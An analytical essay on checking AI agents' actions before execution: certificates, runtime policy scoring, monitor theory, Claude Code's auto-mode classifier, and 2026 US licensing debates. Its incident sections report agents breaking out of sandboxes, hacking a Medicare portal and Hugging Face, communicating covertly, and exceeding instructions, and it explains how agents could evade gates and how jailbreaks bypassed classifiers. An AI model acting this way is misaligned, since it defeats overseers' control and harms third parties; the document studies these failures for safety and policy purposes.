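An imaginary tax takes 20 per cent of income above £10,000. An employer signs a statement that a worker earned £40,000, and the AI calculates that the worker owes £6,000. Since 20 per cent of £30,000 is £6,000, the AI can prove that its answer complies with the tax rule. It could not prove this for an answer of £5,500. But the proof does not establish that £40,000 was the worker's whole income. Avni and colleagues place both the truth of the inputs and the correctness of the published rule outside the method's scope.

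Before acting on an answer, the user has an independent program check the proof. The user then records a timestamped, sealed commitment to the question, rule, answer, proof and checker version on a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The proof stays private until an audit. If the answer later causes trouble, the user can't deny having relied on it or replace the evidence with something more favorable.

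*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) applies a similar principle to agents. An agent proposes a plan with supporting evidence, a separate certifier approves it, rejects it or refers it to a stronger reviewer, and an executor carries out only approved plans. The agent can't approve its own plan, however convincing its explanation. A payment may look normal even though the approval behind it is out of date or the recipient's account details have changed, so the certifier would require evidence on both points before any money moved. The certifier examines the whole plan because steps that are acceptable individually can break a rule together.

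The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let P be the set of plans that the policy permits and C the set that the certifier approves. Assume that the certifier is "sound", meaning that it never approves a plan the policy forbids:

C ⊆ P

If the executor carries out only plans in C, the set the certifier approves, every plan it carries out is also in P, the set of acceptable plans. This guarantee holds even if the certifier rejects many acceptable plans, but not if it approves an unacceptable one. The execution must also match the approved plan or stop before doing anything irreversible.

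The guarantee depends on the certifier being sound, which the argument assumes but does not prove. A proof checker can come close to soundness, but a classifier can't because it sometimes misses harmful outputs. Liu Yanglet and colleagues also count human approval as possible evidence for a certificate, and people make mistakes too. An organisation could therefore adopt the slogan "no certificate, no execution" with a certifier too weak to support the guarantee.

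Even a sound checker can enforce only the conditions it is given. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested this with an agent that managed files in an isolated system. Before each action, the proof-checking language Lean had to confirm that the action met a set of written conditions. This check blocked 67 per cent of the unsafe actions that the experimenter injected, compared with 28 per cent for a simple list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions. It missed its 95 per cent target because some conditions were too narrow to rule out the remaining unsafe actions, even though the proofs were valid. These conditions could be identified from the log.

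### Gatekeepers for the physical world

An AI needs only the inputs and the tax rules to prove that a tax calculation is right, but proving that a plan for running a power grid won't cause a blackout also requires a description of the grid.

An approach called guaranteed safe AI tries to prove that an AI system's effects will be acceptable. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. A gatekeeper would let the system act only if the proof passed. This would be the most ambitious kind of check, but its guarantee is only for the world model. If a model of a power grid leaves out a faulty transformer, for example,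 the system could pass the check and still cause a blackout.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this idea with a £59 million programme, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

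The programme has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected, which left little reason to fund specialised ones to write the proofs. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and verification. It later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA wrote that events had by then disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

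Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, set out the programme's new direction in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA has not concluded that gatekeepers are technically impossible. The programme now develops tools that help AI agents produce verified software, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. In September 2026 it was still taking applications for cybersecurity funding, and several projects on the underlying mathematics were still active, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

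### What can a specification cover?

A proof needs a specification precise enough to settle every case. People can often write one for computer code, such as a requirement that a program never read outside its own area of memory. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Arithmetic and access rules are also good candidates for precise specification. Avni and colleagues add a vehicle's compliance with driving rules over a limited period.

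No comparable specification exists for good advice or fair persuasion. A computer can confirm that a letter has fewer than 300 words and that every document it cites exists, but it has no formal test for whether the letter manipulates a lonely person into giving away money. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose from their method, and Koomullil excludes creative writing and other open-ended text. According to Koomullil, the method can prove that an output meets a stated specification, but proving that a diagnosis or a legal argument is correct would require a formal description of the world.

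Some checks on prose fall between these extremes. In Koomullil's example, a medical tool recommends a drug as suitable for a patient's kidney function, although the drug's official label, which the tool has retrieved, contradicts this. A gate can break the answer into separate claims, compare each with the retrieved documents and block the answer if they contradict too much of it. In a test on general-knowledge questions, such a gate caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4 per cent of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6 per cent to catch them all. But the gate still relies on an AI model to detect contradictions. The proof covers only what the software does with the model's result, and it offers no protection if the documents are wrong.

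The strongest checks are therefore available mainly for actions in well-defined systems. For text that goes straight to a reader, including instructions for making a weapon, the main automatic check is still a classifier, the weakest of the four.

### Who writes the rule?

Every gate enforces a rule that somebody chose. Anthropic wrote the constitution behind its classifiers. The organisation that uses Salfeld-Nebgen's hub decides which actions need evidence and what the evidence must show. Under proof-carrying output, a public authority would publish the rule. Ammann argues that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully.

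It is easy to make mistakes when turning an intention into a precise rule. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who wants band members to be able to download an unreleased album. An AI might translate this as "any user whose role is band member", which would admit the members of every band on the site. The rule is valid and easy to read, and later checks would enforce it perfectly, so only someone who knows what the musician meant can spot the mistake.

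Their system, AutoCedar, tries to catch such errors early. It splits the requirements into small pieces, and a reviewer, either a person or another AI model, approves each one before the AI writes the full policy. If the requirements don't state whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system requests clarification. It then checks the policy against the approved pieces and sends any failures back for repair. In a test of 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 89 per cent, compared with 66 per cent when the same AI model wrote the policy directly. Even with review, about one policy in nine differed from the intended one.

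Automated searches for bugs won't necessarily find these mistakes. A program that misuses memory may crash, which shows that something is wrong even if nobody wrote down what the program should do. But a program that lets one patient read another's records can run normally. It is faulty only because it breaks a privacy rule, and a gate can't enforce that rule if nobody has written it down.

A perfectly translated rule can still be the wrong one. Someone has to decide whether to accept one harmful renewal in 10,000 or one in a million, and patients, clinics and the company selling the agent may disagree. The company has a financial reason to prefer a lenient rule. ARIA's programme includes research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks, and on ways to combine their preferences when they differ. A regulator could instead write the rule itself or approve one the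 company proposes. That would bring back approval in advance, but of a rule, which people can read and debate, unlike a model's weights.

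## Can checks on single actions catch harm spread over many steps?

An office agent has to read confidential files to write reports, and it has to send email to deliver them. A gate that checks each action separately will allow both. But if the agent reads a confidential file and then emails the contents to an outsider, the two permitted actions together cause a leak.

Checking the text of the email helps only when the secret is recognisable. A filter can find a social security number, but it can't detect that an ordinary-looking sales figure came from a restricted database. The gate needs a record of the agent's earlier actions to catch that.

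### Rules that depend on earlier steps

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes a gate that judges each action in light of the agent's execution path, the ordered record of the steps it has taken on the task. Before each step, the gate applies a set of policies. A policy is a function that takes four inputs and returns a number from 0 to 1:

π(A, P, s*, Σ)

A identifies the agent and its registered purpose, P is the path so far, s* is the agent's proposed action, and Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. The same inputs must give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce the decision.

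The gate then combines the results of all the policies into one score:

v = 1 − Π(1 − π_j)

Each term 1 − π_j is the probability that the action complies with policy j. Multiplying these terms (the symbol Π) gives the probability that it complies with every policy, so v is the probability that it breaks at least one.

Suppose the office agent has read a file rated 4 out of 5 for sensitivity and is about to email someone outside the company. One policy scores outgoing messages by the most sensitive data the agent has read, which gives 4/5, or 0.8. Another policy, meant to guard against runaway agents, gives a score that rises as the task gets longer and is 0.1 at step 10 of a maximum of 100. The combined score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82. If the agent had read only public files, the same email would score 0.1.

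The organisation decides which scores let an action through, which pause it for a person's approval and which end the task. It can't just minimise risk, because a gate that blocked every action would prevent all useful work along with every violation.

Ordinary access control is a special case of this scheme. It scores an action 0 if the agent has permission for that type of action and 1 if it doesn't, whatever the agent did before, so the email would score 0 on both paths. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never email confidential data", makes a leak less likely, but it isn't a policy in this sense because nothing stops the email if the agent ignores the instruction.

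To enforce some rules, a gate must check the shared record as well as an agent's path. Imagine a bank where one agent advises companies on takeovers and another trades shares, with an information barrier between them. The advisory agent reads about a secret takeover and then passes a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's path contains only an ordinary request, so a gate that checked only that path would find nothing wrong. The shared record shows that the request came from an agent that had read restricted data, and the barrier policy can give any contact between the two sides a score of 1.

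For most policies, the gate can keep a short summary of the path, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path at every step. But the summary has to contain enough detail. One of the paper's example policies requires a human approval somewhere in the path before a high-risk agent acts outside the organisation. Read literally, this policy would let an approval at step 3 also cover an unrelated email at step 300.

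*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* reports no experiments, and it describes a product from Kyvvu, a company where two of its authors work. The product treats the scores as ratings of severity because nobody yet has enough labelled records of agents' behaviour to turn the scores into real probabilities. The formula assumes that violations of different policies are independent. If 20 policies each give an action a score of 0.05, the combined score is 0.64, which might be enough to block the action even though no single policy would. The paper recommends running new policies for a while without enforcing them to see what they would have blocked.

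### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000) worked out the limits of gates like this in *Enforceable Security Policies*. The paper considers a monitor that watches a program one step at a time and stops it if the next step would break a rule. The monitor has a record of what the program has done in this run, but no information about what it will do later or what it would have done in a different run.

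Schneider's first worked example addresses the office agent's problem with a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to "file read" and from then on allows everything except sending.

Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. The monitor must be able to judge each run without comparing it with other runs. Nothing that happens after a violation can repair it. Every violation must become apparent after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, and they all have the form "this bad thing never happens". Basin et al. (2012) note that rules about what a program may do given its history fit this form. The information barrier also fits if one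 treats all the bank's agents as a single program.

A monitor can't tell from a single run whether an agent has broken a rule against leaking information, because that depends on what the agent would have written in other runs. Suppose the agent reads a confidential sales forecast and then emails an outsider, "Let's meet on Tuesday." This is harmless if the agent would have suggested Tuesday regardless of the forecast. But if it would have suggested Wednesday had the forecast been worse, the email reveals something about the forecast.

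A monitor can still prevent leaks with a stricter rule, such as no outside email after the agent reads a confidential file, but that rule also blocks the harmless invitation. The policy that scores an email by the most sensitive file the agent has read involves the same tradeoff. It scores the email by what the agent could reveal because the gate can't reliably measure what the email actually contains.

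A requirement that the task gets done falls outside the limit for a different reason. Suppose the patient must eventually get the prescription renewal. The agent could always renew it at the next step, so no delay is ever long enough to prove the rule broken. Stopping the agent wouldn't get the prescription renewed either. In Schneider's example of a customer who has paid for a service, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the service is delivered, but it can't make the seller deliver it.

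Adding a deadline solves only part of the problem. "The patient gets the renewal by noon on Friday" is a safety property, because missing the deadline is a definite bad event. But the monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline can pass after the monitor stops the agent. It could enforce a limit of 50 steps, since a stopped agent takes no more steps. An action gate can therefore keep a prescribing agent from issuing a dangerous renewal, but a clinic needs another way to make sure patients get their drugs.

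Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, later studied monitors that can hold back a program's actions and insert their own, as well as stop the program. Such a monitor can let the program carry on as if its actions had taken effect, and release them only once the whole series is valid. Databases do something similar with transactions. For example, a hospital might require an agent to log the reason for every set of changes to a patient's record. If the agent starts making changes before it writes the log entry, it breaks this rule until the entry is added. A monitor that can only stop the agent would have to do so before the entry is written, but one that can hold actions back can wait for the entry and then release everything together.

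This works only for actions that can wait. If an agent needs the reply to an email before it can continue, the monitor must decide whether to send the email before seeing what the agent does with the reply. The same is true of a request to an outside website when the answer determines what the agent does next. Holding actions back also doesn't solve the problem of information flow, because the monitor still observes only one run.

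All these results assume that the monitor sees every relevant action. A rule against sending has to cover every way of sending, and Schneider warned that some of these might be deep inside the system. An agent that writes code makes this harder because it can put several actions into one script. If the gate treats running the script as a single step, it may not detect that the script reads a confidential file and sends it out. The operator can run such code in a closed environment or have the gate check each system call the script makes.

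An agent that knew the gate's thresholds could also deliberately keep every step below them, as a bank customer might split a large deposit to avoid a report. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* considers this unlikely for the agents of early 2026 but calls that assumption fragile. One possible defence is to simulate the agent's next few steps before allowing the current one. The check would then depend on predicting what the agent will do, which could reintroduce the uncertainty that fixed rules are supposed to avoid.

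### People and classifiers as gates

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for users' approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

A controlled test gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of "auto mode", in which a classifier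 decides instead of the user.

| Gate | Dangerous commands blocked (of 1,053) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 937 | 89% |

The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands and still let 110 through. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

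The test probably somewhat understates how well people do, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session suggests that the number of requests is a big part of the problem. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for individual actions. People may be more useful as a check when an agent asks them rarely, about something large enough to think about.

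Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because another AI model graded the harm, and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

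Approving a single action also leaves the agent's earlier steps unexamined. Each might look harmless, even if together they already break a rule. A reviewer needs to see the relevant steps, but a long record is hard to read under time pressure. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* therefore suggests that the gate should determine when to involve a person and what to show them.

Claude Code's classifier takes earlier steps into account. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the commands the agent has issued, including the proposed one. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file might contain instructions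 planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks useful facts. For instance, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

Like Anthropic's weapons classifier, the system works in two stages. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

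Even if the cases were a random sample, there are only 52 of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The 11 per cent miss rate in the later test with paid testers is not directly comparable, because those commands were clearly dangerous and Anthropic had since worked on the classifier. In separate tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, improvements to the classifier reduced its miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent.

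In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Knowing the full sequence of steps doesn't settle such cases, because the classifier must still interpret what the user meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

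### How errors add up

A false alarm rate that looks tiny for one action can be substantial for a long task. Suppose a gate wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, and an agent needs 500 harmless actions to finish its work. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.996^500 ≈ 0.865

or about 86.5 per cent. On average, there would be two false alarms per task. To keep the probability below 5 per cent, the gate could wrongly block only about one action in 10,000. In practice the errors may cluster, with many in a task that uses an unusual tool and none in most others. In that case fewer tasks would be affected, but those would be interrupted more often.

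The effect of false alarms on long tasks depends on what happens after a block. If every block ended the task, few long tasks would finish. Claude Code instead gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in. If no user is available, it ends the session.

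Letting the agent retry also gives a dangerous action more chances to get through. If the gate misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that makes five dangerous attempts will get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.83^5, or about 61 per cent. Stopping the agent after three blocks in a row reduces this to about 43 per cent. Repeating an identical command should succeed less often than this, because the classifier would probably give the same answer each time. But an agent that tries a different method each time could succeed more often, because it is in effect searching for the gate's weak points.

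OpenAI found this kind of persistence in a model built for long tasks. The company had told the model to post its results from a programming benchmark only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, initially prevented this, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted the results. A limit on failed attempts might have stopped the search, if the gate had recognised the attempts as part of the same effort.

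Harm spread over several steps can also be easier to catch, because the gate has more chances to intervene. If an attack needs three steps that each look dangerous, and the gate has an independent 17 per cent chance of missing each one, all three get through about 0.5 per cent of the time. This doesn't help with the office agent's leak, where neither step looks dangerous on its own.

Long tasks also leave more time for facts to change after an approval, a risk that Salfeld-Nebgen's hub faces too. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The paper's proposed gate records every fact an approval depended on. If one of them changes, the approval lapses, and the gate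 checks again just before the action. Rechecking the amount would catch the problem in this example, but an approval may also depend on who gave it or which version of a rule applied.

In a scripted test of 42 cases, the system found 15 approvals that later events had made invalid. It held back 14 of the approved actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck anything, so the test shows that the method works as specified but not that it is better than other ways of rechecking.

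### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved agents that AI companies were using internally, which a release licence does not cover. An action gate can cover them, and Anthropic uses one, called auto mode, for its staff's work with Claude Code. In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down about 2,000 running processes and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic reports that the gate blocked both. The company chose to publicise these successes, so they show that a gate can work on in-house agents but not how often it does.

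OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website had a different outcome. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later said the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

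OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a similar assurance in September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), but criticised the company's response (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

A licence required before in-house use would have covered the agent. But the regulator would have had to discover in tests that a question about medical spending could lead to hacking. The licence's conditions might have been more useful, since they could have required OpenAI to put a gate on the agent's actions.

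The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A simple access rule might not have helped, because an agent needs permission to send requests to websites to do research on the web. A gate that compared the content of each request with the task would have had a better chance. Research on medical spending doesn't require running commands on a government server, and the failed attempt to get non-public data elsewhere was another warning sign. But these signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, and a classifier that missed as often as Claude Code's could have let the request through.

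The portal itself could also have had a check. If the server had rejected instructions from the public page, the attack would have failed whichever model was behind it.

OpenAI discovered the breach by reviewing records of billions of past agent runs. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, and emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September. Agency staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The review let the agency investigate and repair the weakness, but it came too late to prevent the intrusion.

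In July, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal research model was responsible for much of the activity. The agents had also begun to communicate with each other through an internal software store, and a check that followed each agent separately could easily miss this communication. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

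This creates a problem for licensing, because a regulator needs the same kind of test to find out how dangerous a model is. With the safeguards on, the test may underestimate the danger, but with them off, the test itself can cause harm. The tester can reduce this conflict by placing the gate at the edge of the test environment, where it blocks connections to real systems but lets the model attack simulated ones. The gate must not depend on software the agents can reach. In July, the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software store they had been using to communicate.

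## What have governments done so far?

In June 2026, the US government forced a model off the market because of a weakness in its gate, then let it return after the developer strengthened the gate. No federal law required approval for AI models at the time, and Congress had not passed one by early December. China requires public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch and to filter content afterwards. The European Union (EU) will require AI for certain sensitive uses to be assessed before sale, and for one of those uses, two people will have to confirm each result.

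### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. President Donald Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. Under a separate clause, nothing in this arrangement authorizes mandatory licensing.

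On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a single new model. The public version, Fable 5, has classifiers that block much cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of vetted partners to help them defend computer systems.

Three days later, the government applied export controls to both versions. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both versions for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

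Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the export controls did not keep this particular ability from attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in showing this, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could repeat the test.

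Anthropic nevertheless worked closely with the government to train a stricter classifier. It says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish a figure for these.

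On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model was publicly available again the next day.

The 99 per cent figure covers only one technique, which the developer already knew about and had trained the classifier to stop. It doesn't show what share of all harmful requests Fable 5's gate blocks, and it gives little indication of how the gate would do against an unreported technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, provides broader evidence. Its researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring about Fable 5 but makes the withdrawal harder to explain, because the safeguards CAISI praised include those in place on 12 June.

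### How serious is a bypass?

Part of the disagreement was about what a successful bypass proves. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who slightly bypasses the classifier may therefore only get the model to do routine work, such as finding a common bug, and Anthropic thinks this happened at Amazon. A "universal jailbreak", which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, would be much worse. Nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

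The government had no agreed scale for telling these cases apart. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

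The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. A scale like this could help a regulator decide whether a fault in a gate justifies suspending the model or only requires a repair. But the companies drafting it sell AI models or access to them, so a regulator would want a say in setting the thresholds.

The June penalty applied to the whole model, as a suspended licence would, although the fault and the repair were both in the gate. The case of Mythos 5 shows why approving the model alone would have been too crude. The government was willing to let the public use the model behind a strict gate and vetted organisations use it behind a looser one. In effect, it approved a combination of a model, a gate and a group of users. The model deployment card in *Certified Safe* would work similarly.

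This approach is difficult in practice because a developer can adjust a classifier at any time, whereas it may retrain a model a few times a year. Anthropic plans to keep refining the new classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests, but each refinement could also let more harmful ones through. Reviewing every change would delay urgent repairs, but if a regulator reviewed none, the classifier in use might no longer be the one it had approved.

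### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. At the US government's request, it instead began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats this as the point when government approval of public releases became a practice.

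If a model is good at finding software flaws, a staged release can give the organisations that run power grids and banks extra days to find and repair their own flaws before attackers get the same tool. This works only if the partners include the organisations most at risk, and outsiders could not judge that because the list of partners was not public.

### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the US administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It says companies comply because they have seen what happened to Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The think tank warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access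 to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a model whose maker had fallen out of favour. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes licensing AI but considers the current arrangement worse in some ways. A regulator like the FDA must stay within its legal powers, give public reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the government justified the controls with verbal evidence rather than an expert report. Developers still don't know what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make the next one safe enough.

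In *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) makes much the same complaint but draws the opposite policy conclusion. Sexton wants mandatory vetting, in which someone must decide before release whether a frontier model is safe and the public can see how they decided. The officials who acted on Amazon's warning had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations of Fable 5. GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, faced no such order. Sexton acknowledges that formal vetting has its own risks. An agency can take years to review a product that its makers replace within months, and a White House could use a legal veto for political ends just as easily as an improvised one.

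The administration describes its policy as cooperation. On the day Trump and six companies signed a safety accord in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). This description fits the government's handling of GPT-5.6 better than its handling of Fable 5. OpenAI agreed to a request, although it may have felt it had little choice, whereas Anthropic received an order.

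Approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, needs both required testing and a veto. In June 2026 the government used something close to a veto, but no rule required any particular test. Critics are right that a company now has reason to seek approval before a release, but the system lacks required testing, which is the part of licensing that produces evidence. A veto without a published standard gives developers much more reason to stay on good terms with officials than to run a test that might go badly.

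The veto also relies on export controls, which were designed for a different purpose, to restrict who may receive a technology. They stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell its American users from foreign ones. A developer with reliable identity checks might have kept its American customers. If Anthropic had published the model's weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June could not have recalled them.

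### What Congress is considering

By December 2026, members of Congress and AI companies had proposed several ways to give the government formal power to block models. The proposals differ in who would hold that power and what that person would have to show to use it.

| Proposal | Who could block | What they could block | On what showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Secretary of Commerce | A model in development or in use | Imminent catastrophic risk |
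| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release of an advanced model | None needed; release requires approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Secretary of Commerce | Release of a model | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Federal government | Release of certain advanced models | The government judges the model unsafe; the company can go to court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal government, through a court | A model | Imminent catastrophic risk, shown to the court |
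| Amodei's plan | Federal government | Training of a model | The training is too risky |
| White House Accord | Nobody | Nothing | Does not apply |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, and the House referred the bill to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the bill, the government would license private firms, called independent verification organisations, to inspect developers. The largest developers would each have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the firm found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

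The bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold *Certified Safe* uses. The total includes operations from the original training and the developer's later fine-tuning, but not those the model uses to answer.

An emergency order requires a catastrophic risk, which, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, means harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal fell far short of that threshold. The Amazon report probably wouldn't have qualified either, if weaker models could do what it described. Sexton's main objection is that the July bill never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should reach the public. If the verifier found nothing alarming or had not finished its review, the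 developer could release the model.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two proposals that appeared the same week. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

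Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to model licensing as *Certified Safe* describes it, because developers could not release an advanced model without approval. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would leave testing to independent verifiers, though their independence is questionable when the developer pays them.

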